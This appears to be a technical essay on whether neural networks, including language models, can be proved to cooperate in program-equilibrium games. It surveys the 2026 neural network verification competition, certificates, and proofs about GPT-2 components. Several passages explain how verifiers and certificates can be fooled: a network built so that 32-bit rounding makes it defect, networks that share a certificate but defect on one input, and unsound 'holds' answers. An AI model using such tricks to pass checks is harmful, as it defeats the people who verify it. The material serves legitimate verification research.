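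Statement (a) is that N cooperates if DupocBot's cooperation is provable. This is N's half of the premise of Löb's theorem, and DupocBot's half follows from its code. Statement (b) is that invalid proofs don't lead N to cooperate, which makes N unexploitable if the proof system is sound. N's owner needs (b), but DupocBot doesn't, because it relies on its own proof about N.

As with FairBot, (a) must be provable, not just true. Critch builds this requirement into his definition of a G-fair program. For N, a proof of (a) must show that billions of multiplications and additions have the same effect for every valid proof N might receive.

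Critch and colleagues illustrate this division of work with two human institutions that both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement's argument is circular but valid, because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and each has inspected the other's policies, culture and staff and attached the records. They note that most of the work goes into adopting such policies and producing the records. For a network, training would have to instil the policy, and a proof of (a) would serve as the inspection record. Löb's theorem removes the infinite regress between the two players, but it doesn't make (a) easier to prove.

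A trace cannot replace (a). Suppose the players agree in advance on one string s and try to trace N only on s. Since DupocBot cooperates only if a proof of N's cooperation exists, s has to establish that there is one. If s did this by including the trace of N reading s, the trace would begin with s and then continue, so it would be longer than the string that contains it. Löb's theorem avoids this problem by using (a), a general argument that covers all valid proofs and can be much shorter than the computation it describes.

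Local robustness proofs do not help either. Changing one symbol can make a valid proof invalid, so a network that was robust around a valid proof would accept invalid ones. To satisfy (a) and (b), N must give the same verdict as a proof checker on every string it can receive.

The bounded theorem guarantees cooperation only for k above some threshold. A trained network has fixed weights and usually a limit on input length, so nobody can raise its k until the theorem applies. To apply the theorem to N, one would have to know the threshold and show that it lies below N's limit. The threshold is still unknown even for two copies of DupocBot.

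### How long the sentence is

Any such proof has to name the program it is about, and a name for N has to specify its weights, so the proof must be at least as long as that specification.

A small network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs has 250 + 5 × 2,500 + 250 = 13,000 weights, not counting biases. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 416,000 bits. A hypothetical model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If a proof uses one symbol per bit, it needs that many symbols just to write out the model's weights, before any reasoning about them.

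Critch and colleagues use budgets of 10⁹ and 10¹² symbols, among others, in their examples. They estimate that a billion characters fill about 200,000 pages. At that rate, the small network would fill about 83 pages and the large one about 3.2 billion. The table also gives a rough size for the multiplications in a trace, done by hand in binary. It includes the additional budget of 6ℓ² symbols from Critch's theorem on G-fair programs, where ℓ is the length of the source code.

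| | 13,000 weights, 32 bits | 10¹² weights, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weights | 416,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Compared with k = 10⁹ | 0.04% of the budget | 16,000 times the budget |
| Compared with k = 10¹² | 0.00004% of the budget | 16 times the budget |
| Digits in the long multiplications of a trace | about 13 million | about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ per input token |
| Additional budget 6ℓ² | about 10¹² | about 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

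The small network's proof, including the trace, fits easily into a budget of a billion. The large one needs a bigger budget, but whoever writes DupocBot chooses k, and Critch uses 10¹⁰⁰ as an example. A checker that reads a billion symbols per second would read the large network's weights in about four and a half hours. Checking the multiplications for an input of 1,000 tokens would take it about eight years, but many machines could share the work because the steps of a trace can be checked separately. So for a single fixed input, a proof about a large network is still possible, though it takes much more computation.

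Shorter names for N are of limited help. Critch's proof system allows abbreviations, but a proof must still write out the weights once. Lossless compression of the weights would shorten the name only by the amount the compression saves. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, might take only 256 bits. But many possible files have the same hash, and PA cannot prove that all of them cooperate if some of them don't. Relying on the hash therefore requires the further assumption that nobody can find a second file that matches it.

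The calculation is worse for a network that reads proofs. A valid s proves that DupocBot cooperates with N, so s must specify N, which makes it at least as long as N's weights. An input of a million tokens at 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10⁷ bits, a millionth of what the trillion-weight network would have to read about itself. An ordinary program could check the proof and report the result to N, but then that program would be making much of the decision instead of N.

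### Which networks share the certificate

Most evidence about networks is weaker than a proof about the encounter itself. Duclaux and colleagues' theory of partial transparency offers a way to judge such evidence. In the theory, each program receives a belief about the other player's program instead of that program's code. The belief assigns probabilities to the programs the other player might have submitted. A transparency map τ determines which belief each program produces. If τ maps two programs to the same belief, the other side cannot tell them apart.

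A player has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program π they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive, and every action x. There is another program ρ such that

1. τ(ρ) = τ(π), so the other player cannot tell ρ from π, and
2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, letting programs respond to each other adds no new non-random equilibrium outcomes to the original game. To see why, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 can replace their program with one that looks the same but defects. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates. Player 1 now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.

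In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate undetectably. That player defects in every equilibrium, and the other then does better by defecting as well.

Duclaux and colleagues also derive a counting condition. Every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each action, which means at least two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When each program reads the other's exact code, every group has only one member, and neither player has undetectable deviations.

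A certificate about a network divides networks into groups in the same way, because a player who sees only the certificate can't tell apart the networks that share it. If any network with the same certificate could defect in this encounter, a player who cooperates because of the certificate is exploitable. There are 2^416,000 ways to set the bits of the small network's weights, and a certificate of 1,000 bits can distinguish at most 2^1,000 groups, so some groups must be enormous. Their size does no harm as long as every member cooperates.

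The test applies to a certificate that Agarwal and colleagues propose for language models. Their statistical procedure compares a model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states that is easier to analyse. It tests, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the two probability distributions over texts differ by at most ε in total. If a model passes and we change only what it writes after the text d, from C to D, the total difference changes by at most twice the probability that the model generates d. For a specific program of several hundred tokens, that probability is normally far too small for the procedure to detect, so the altered model would also pass, even though it would defect.

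Partial information can support cooperation if there are few possible counterparts. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight known programs, including DefectBot and DupocBot. Each program cooperated if its belief gave a probability of at least α to counterparts with which it would cooperate under full information. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removed. When the signal depended on how similarly programs behave, and α was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. For α = 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. For α = 1, when programs insist on certainty, cooperation required full transparency. (All of these figures assume that short proofs of failed searches don't exist in the cases that are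 still open.)

With a lower α, DupocBot can be exploited, since its counterpart may be a program to which it gave a low probability. There are also far more than eight possible networks. Whoever trains a network can usually train another that behaves almost identically but defects on one particular input. If the evidence about N doesn't constrain its behaviour on that input, such a network remains in the same group as N. Duclaux and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers internally, to help identify features on which other agents could base their decisions. Such a feature would pass the test only if no network with that feature defects.

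A player that wants DupocBot's guarantee needs a proof that meets six requirements. If the proof fails the length requirement, the players don't cooperate, while failing any of the others can lead the player to cooperate with a defector.

| Demand | What it requires | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The proof uses the same rounding and order of operations as the machine that runs N. | Rounding reverses two close scores, and N defects. |
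| All relevant contexts | The proof covers every input that N may receive in the encounter. If N reads proofs, this includes every valid one. | N defects in a context that the proof leaves out. |
| A checkable proof | A mechanical checker can follow every step to the conclusion that N cooperates with this DupocBot. | A network with the same test results or statistics defects. |
| Length within k | N's weights and all the reasoning about them fit into k symbols. | DupocBot defects against a network that would have cooperated. |
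| Soundness | Everything that the proof system proves is true. | The system proves that N cooperates, and N defects. |
| Identity with the program that acts | The program named in the proof is the one whose action counts. | The proof is about one network, and another one plays. |

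## The 2026 verification competition: small networks and image classifiers

Since 2020, researchers have compared neural network verifiers in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2026 results, which the organisers presented in July, give a good idea of how large a network and how broad a claim current tools can handle. They also show how often the tools are wrong, which matters a great deal to a player that decides whether to cooperate based on a verifier's answer.

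### Bounds first, then cases

The best tools compute bounds on a network's output and divide the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network small enough to do this by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
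- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose y is the network's score for D and its score for C is always 2.2. The network then cooperates on every input if y is always below 2.2.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove the claim. The method ignores how h₁ and h₂ depend on each other. They can't both reach their upper limits, because h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0.

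Linear bounds keep some of it by expressing each neuron in terms of the inputs. The first neuron is easy, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative and so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. For the second, the graph of ReLU between −1 and 1 lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Together these give

y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

This is better, but still above 2.2. The remaining error comes from h₂, whose input can have either sign, so the next step is to treat the two signs separately:

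- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

In both cases y stays below 2.2, so the network always cooperates.

A neuron like h₁, whose input keeps its sign over the whole set, is called stable. Only unstable neurons like h₂ need splitting. The general procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits a neuron or an input range if the bounds are too loose, and repeats this within each case until it proves every case or finds a counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), does this for many cases at once on a graphics processor. It also adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to make the bounds as tight as possible, using the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

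### Why the number of cases explodes

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds settle most cases early, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the early verifier Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete.

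Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows the reason. In 3-SAT, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause joins three conditions with "or". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the clause is false (a = b = 0 and c = 1) and 0 for every other combination of true and false. An added term for each variable, a − ReLU(2a − 1), rules out values such as 0.5, because it is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

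The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms 0. A verifier that could quickly settle every claim about such networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Edoardo Manino used this kind of encoding for a benchmark in the competition, with puzzles of 2 to 100 variables whose answers he knew in advance. Four tools got all 100 puzzles right, so worst-case hardness is little guide to whether tools can solve problems of this size.

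A verifier is complete if it always reaches a true or false answer given enough time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the French tool PyRAT describe it this way for ReLU networks. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", as one that used only intervals or linear bounds would have done in the example above. In practice, a complete verifier can also run out of time.

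A verifier can be sound without being complete. If DupocBot relied on such a verifier, it would sometimes defect against a network that would have cooperated, whereas an unsound verifier might lead it to cooperate with a defector.

### How the competition works

An instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for correctly answering that the property holds or for finding a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score if the guess is wrong less than one time in sixteen. A player who wants DupocBot's guarantee could accept only a much lower error rate.

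The organisers usually do not know the right answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. A false "holds" result is therefore detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's author knew the answer.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, compared with seven in the 2025 ranking. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and decided 3,164 of the instances, or 94%. It reported that the property holds in 1,982 instances and found a counterexample in 1,182.

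Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances and no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code and describe it as "vibe-coded". It combines most of the known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound method that they think may be new.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without splitting any neurons. These methods were enough to solve 1,551 instances, almost half of the total.

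### From 13,000 weights to 138 million

The benchmarks differ greatly in what they ask. The table shows six of them, with the answers of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Property | Holds | Violated | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two safety conditions in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
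| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Robustness around one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Robustness around one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Robustness around one image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Robustness around one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the two aircraft's positions and movements, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The earlier calculation used one of these networks, whose weights would fill about 83 pages. One property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When Katz and colleagues first checked these properties, the runs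 took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds.

The two vision transformers are the networks in the competition most similar to a language model, since they use the same architecture. One has only two layers and the other three, and they classify small colour images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. The property being verified allows every colour value to change by 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided within the 100-second limit.

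Another tool, ACT, answered "holds" for all 200 images in little more than a second each, including dozens that no other tool decided. No known counterexample contradicts these answers. However, the benchmark's creators had removed most images for which a counterexample exists, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that printed "holds" without analyzing the network would have got the same score, so the competition results don't establish whether ACT's answers are correct, though they may well be.

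VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties. Fifteen took between 9 and 26 seconds each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Vibecheck proved 16 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

The network is large, but the properties are narrow. Each concerns one photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change, so a network could have the same certificate and still misclassify every other photograph. One pixel in 8-bit colour can take about 17 million values, while this image format allows about 10^362,508 possible images.

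The number of weights is thus a poor measure of difficulty. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and when the inputs hardly change, most neurons can remain stable however large the network is. The traffic-sign networks have about a hundredth of VGG-16's weights, but their properties allow every pixel to change by up to 15 steps, and the networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1 instead of ReLU. No tool proved any of the 45 properties.

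How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones. This is always possible in principle, because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) for every number t. The two leading tools decided all 120 instances of this benchmark, but SuperSimple decided only 52. A player who wants its cooperation to be proved therefore has a reason to submit a network that is easy to analyse, as FairBot's counterparts do.

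### A classifier that gets its text as numbers

One benchmark, safeNLP, involves language. Part of it concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question the chatbot has to recognise to answer truthfully. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 weights classifies the list. For each sentence, Marco Casadio and colleagues generated several rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances, and the property holds in 418 of them.

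The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. If a player read its counterpart's source code in this way, the language model might turn DupocBot and a copy with one altered line into nearly the same list of numbers. A proof about the box would then cover both, and the network would treat a cooperator and a defector alike.

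Proofs about language models themselves are a separate line of research, and so far they reach only parts of a model such as GPT-2.

### Wrong answers

The organisers count an answer as incorrect if it is false or if the tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
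| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | The 3-SAT puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | The 3-SAT puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright | 0 | |

Of these errors, only a false "holds" would be dangerous to DupocBot. If a tool wrongly reports a defection, its user loses only a chance to cooperate. Agate's author attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The published totals don't separate false "holds" results from the less harmful errors.

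SobolBox's developer says that its "holds" answers are unsound. The tool samples many inputs and searches near those that gave the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation there, it can answer that none exists. Because this is testing rather than proof, a counterpart's designer could place a defection at inputs the tool never checks.

SoundnessBench can expose errors in sounder methods too. The α,β-CROWN team built it with counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find, and their own tool made its only error on it. On most other benchmarks, a false "holds" with an equally well-hidden counterexample would go unnoticed, so a tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound.

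### When rounding changes the action

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about the wrong program if it assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding in the deployed network usually makes only a tiny difference, but one can construct a network for which it decides the outcome. Let the input x be any number between 1 and 3, and let the network compute:

- h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000)
- score for C: ReLU(h − 100,000,000)
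- score for D: 0.5

In exact arithmetic, the score for C is x, which is at least 1, so the network cooperates on the whole interval and a verifier can easily prove it. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing after rounding. The score for C becomes 0, and the network defects on every input in the interval. Training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a player who wanted to exploit DupocBot could write it on purpose. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues also note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that numerical imprecision in verifiers can be exploited maliciously.

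The competition has its own difficulty with rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property's conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute a slightly relaxed version of it, and both could count as correct. For 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed version of a standard program and required the input to meet the conditions exactly. If the output met them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had answered "holds".

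Two opposite answers can therefore both earn points when the scores are nearly tied. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the fixed program also rounds and there is no special reason to think its answer is right. A game does not allow this compromise, because the machine outputs either C or D.

One could close the gap by proving that the score for C exceeds the score for D by more than the largest possible rounding error on the machine that will run the network. This requires a reliable bound on that error, including the effect of the order in which the machine adds numbers. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, on which the competition's fastest methods rely.

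### From a verdict to a proof

When a tool finds that a property is violated, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network. For a property that holds, the competition requires only the answer, not a proof. DupocBot could not accept such an answer from its counterpart. It could run the verifier itself, which takes seconds for a network like ACAS Xu's, but it would have to trust the whole verifier instead of a small proof checker. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

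Researchers already know what such a proof could look like. The small network from the beginning of this section provides an example. Suppose, contrary to the claim, that some input gives y ≥ 2.2. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the network's definition gives three equations:

1. h₁ + h₂ − y = 0
2. x₁ + x₂ − h₁ = 0
3. x₁ − x₂ − h₂ = 0

Adding them gives 2x₁ − y = 0. But x₁ is at most 1 and y is at least 2.2, so 2x₁ − y is at most −0.2 and cannot be 0. In the other case h₂ is 0, and adding the first two equations gives x₁ + x₂ + h₂ − y = 0, whose left side is again at most −0.2.

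A record of this proof needs only the split and, for each case, the factor by which to multiply each equation before adding. The factors are 1, 1, 1 in the first case and 1, 1, 0 in the second. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable factors exist whenever such a system of linear equations and bounds has no solution. Finding the splits and factors may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

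Isac and colleagues used this idea to make the verifier Marabou produce certificates. Marabou is too complex for anyone to verify in full, as Desmartin and colleagues point out, so it makes more sense to check each of its results. The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that had not been proved correct and that used rounded numbers. Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact numbers, written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the system of constraints has no solution. With the new checker, the process took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long on two benchmarks as the original verification and checking.

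This comes close to what DupocBot needs, since the counterpart can do the search and DupocBot only has to run a small verified program. Nobody would have to trust a tool like Vibecheck, so it would not matter that an AI agent wrote most of it.

The theorem about the checker starts from a list of equations, so someone still has to establish that these equations describe the network that will play. The certificate concerns exact arithmetic, so the network above that defects because of rounding would still pass. The certificate also needs an entry for each case in which the search ended, so its length grows with the number of splits. A true property may have no such certificate short enough for DupocBot's budget.

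### Proofs over a whole state space

A robustness proof for an image leaves almost every possible input open. The Cersyve benchmark asks for more. Each of its networks is a safety certificate for a machine that another network controls: it marks some of the machine's states as safe. Yujie Yang and colleagues ask for a proof of two conditions in every state within the machine's range:

- Every state marked as safe satisfies the safety constraint.
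- From a state marked as safe, the controller leads only to another state marked as safe.

If both conditions hold, then by induction a machine that starts in a safe state stays safe at every later step. The network includes the machine's behaviour and its controller, so verifiers can treat everything as one function. Three tools decided all 12 instances. Six of the certificates satisfy both conditions and six do not.

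Such a proof has the form that DupocBot needs when its counterpart's context is unknown: for every context c in S, N(c, d) = C. Suppose a network of ACAS Xu's size uses five measurements to choose between C and D. If S is the full range of those measurements, current verifiers could probably prove or refute this statement, perhaps within seconds. A network with a valid proof could not defect in any context in S, as long as the deployed arithmetic matched the arithmetic assumed in the proof. The proof would cover every input in S, so it would not depend on predicting which ones will occur.

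This works because there are only five inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes to examine for five inputs, but 10³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Methods that use bounds and neuron splits often need to examine far fewer cases, but no tool in the competition proved a property for all possible images.

A network that takes only five measurements as input also cannot read its counterpart's source code. If it is proved to cooperate in every context, it is a CooperateBot, which any defector can exploit. To avoid being exploited, the network needs information about the other player, and if that information is text, the number of possible inputs again becomes very large.

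### Relations between runs and between networks

Athavale and colleagues extend robustness verification from a few chosen inputs to all of them. Their property, global robustness, requires a network to give the same answer to any two close inputs when it is highly confident about both. This is hard to verify because the proof must compare two runs of the network over all pairs of inputs. Verifiers for local robustness handle networks with thousands of neurons, whereas the previous method for global robustness reached 15. Their tool, TwoSafe, reached 500 neurons in a wide network and six layers of 50 in a deep one, which is the size of an ACAS Xu network. They also checked the core of their soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle.

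Global robustness has a weakness as evidence for DupocBot, because a network that defects on every input satisfies it. The property limits how the answer may change between similar inputs but doesn't specify what the answer should be.

Comparing runs is more useful when the property a player wants to verify is itself a comparison. Until recently, the competition's standard format for properties, VNN-LIB, could not express claims about several networks or several runs of the same network, or even a linear relation between a network's input and output. Benchmark designers got around this by changing the networks. For a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak added connections that copy the inputs into the output, so that the property could refer to both. The resulting proof is about the altered network, and applying it to the original requires a further argument.

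Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 removes these restrictions. Two of the first benchmarks available only in the new format were based on ACAS Xu and used networks of 13,000 weights. One concerns monotonicity, the property that increasing an input never decreases the output or, in some cases, never increases it. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 of its instances. In the other, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 properties and refuted the remaining four.

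For two networks N₁ and N₂ that play each other and receive the same context, the new format makes it possible to state:

for every context c in S, it is not the case that N₁(c) = C and N₂(c) = D.

If this holds, N₂ does not exploit N₁ in any of those contexts. This condition is weaker than N₂ always cooperating, because N₂ may defect wherever N₁ defects. It resembles the condition CIMCIC tries to prove, "if I cooperate, then the counterpart cooperates". Unlike CIMCIC, N₁ does not base its action on the proof. Someone outside the game has to verify the pair, and each new counterpart requires a new proof.

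A player could also check whether its counterpart's network gives the same answer as its own on every input in S. No algorithm can decide this for arbitrary programs, which is why CliqueBot compares texts, but a complete verifier can decide it for two ReLU networks of fixed size in exact arithmetic, given enough time. The player could then accept any network that behaves like its own, even one with entirely different weights. If the player knows that its own network cooperates in a given context, a proof of equivalence over S shows that the counterpart's network does too. Teuber and colleagues developed a method for proving equivalence, which Athavale and colleagues later built on. Teuber and colleagues' method bounds each network separately and also tracks the difference between the two layer by layer, which bounds the difference more tightly than the separate bounds alone.

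## GPT-2: proofs about parts of a language model

A system that negotiates in text would most likely be a language model. Researchers who try to prove things about language models often start with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its small version has 124 million weights, slightly fewer than the image classifier VGG-16, and is very small by the standards of 2026. It takes up to 1,024 tokens as input and gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a score for coming next. If the action in the game is whichever of the tokens "C" and "D" scores higher, then "N(c, d) = C for every context c in S" is a precise statement about GPT-2. The proofs published so far cover single layers, single components, or short lists of prompts.

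### Why attention loosens the bounds

Each of GPT-2's 12 layers has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP is a small ordinary network that processes each position separately, and verifiers can treat it much like the networks in the competition.

The attention part has 12 heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each of which is a list of numbers derived from that position's current contents. To score how relevant position j is to position i, the head multiplies the query of i with the key of j, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the values, and the result is its output for position i.

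An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain how this weakens linear bounds. Let x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Two simple upper bounds on their product are

xy ≤ 1 + x − y and xy ≤ 1 − x + y.

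At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1. The second bound gives exactly −1 there, but the first gives 3. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier method always used the same bound. Taking the smaller of the two is more precise, but the result is no longer linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), and verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLU. Liu and colleagues used this identity to tighten the bounds on ten small transformers that classify the sentiment of a sentence. Results were more precise on most of the 1,400 verification tasks, but verification took somewhat longer. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also proposes adjustable linear bounds for these products.

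Bounds also become loose when they ignore that two quantities come from the same input. If x and y are the same number, their product is a square and can't be negative, but separate intervals for x and y still allow −1. A zonotope keeps track of such connections. As *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines it, a zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed directions, and each β ranges from −1 to 1. If x and y both equal β₁, then x − y is exactly 0, while separate intervals allow anything from −2 to 2. Polynomial versions of zonotopes also permit products of the β's, so that xy becomes β₁², which is never negative.

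Softmax causes a similar loss. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights, for which a verifier has found these ranges:

- first weight: 0.5 to 0.7
- second weight: 0.3 to 0.5
- third weight: 0.2 to 0.4

The verifier can't prove from the ranges alone that the first weight is the largest, because they allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits already add up to 1. The weights can therefore only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first is always the largest.

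Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies 25 times, subtracts the mean from the numbers at each position and divides by their standard deviation. If the verifier's set includes points where the standard deviation is close to 0, the bounds on the quotient become enormous. Zhang and colleagues limit them by using the fact that the 768 normalised numbers at a position add up to 0 and their squares add up to 768. Each number must therefore lie between −√767 and √767, or about −27.7 and 27.7. These bounds are finite but too wide to establish much about what the network will do.

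Each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds. When Zhang and colleagues passed their sets through GPT-2 one layer at a time, they could no longer certify anything in the second layer.

### From words to sets of embeddings

GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs of the full 1,024 tokens, so a verifier has to check sets of many texts at once. The competition's image benchmarks use small boxes around an image, and the same idea works for a language model after the model replaces each token with its embedding, which in GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers.

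Unlike an image, whose pixels can change by one brightness step, a text changes by at least one token, so a small box around a text may contain no other text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the usual box radii of 0.001 to 0.002 were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. A box that size holds infinitely many lists of numbers, but the only text in it is the original. If the players in a game exchange text, a proof about the box covers the same single input as an execution trace.

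Sets built from synonyms contain more sentences. For each token, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, form the convex hull of the embeddings of the word and all its synonyms, which is the smallest set that contains these points and everything between them. They then combine the hulls. If ten words in a sentence have eight synonyms each, the combined set contains all 3.5 billion versions of the sentence, and the verifier never has to list them.

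The set also contains points between the synonyms, which don't correspond to any text. If the network changes its answer only at such a point, the verifier can't prove the claim, even though no player could submit that input.

The texts that the set leaves out are more dangerous to DupocBot. The set contains only texts with the same number of tokens in the same order. Inserting "not" into an agreement reverses its meaning and moves every later token by one position, so the altered agreement lies outside the set. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024) noted in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* that earlier verifiers of transformers handled only changes that preserve length, such as word substitutions. They designed a method for arbitrary changes, which has to track how each edit shifts the positions.

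### Does the readable copy match the model?

Ladner and Althoff ask whether people can trust a common way of reading GPT-2's internal computations. They don't try to prove what GPT-2 outputs. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train an interpretable replacement network, in which only a few neurons are active at a time and each has a label such as "workplace culture". One kind of replacement, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces the numbers that pass between layers, and another, the transcoder, imitates an MLP. If DupocBot's author wanted to use a neuron labelled "intends to keep agreements" as evidence, the replacement would have to match the model closely.

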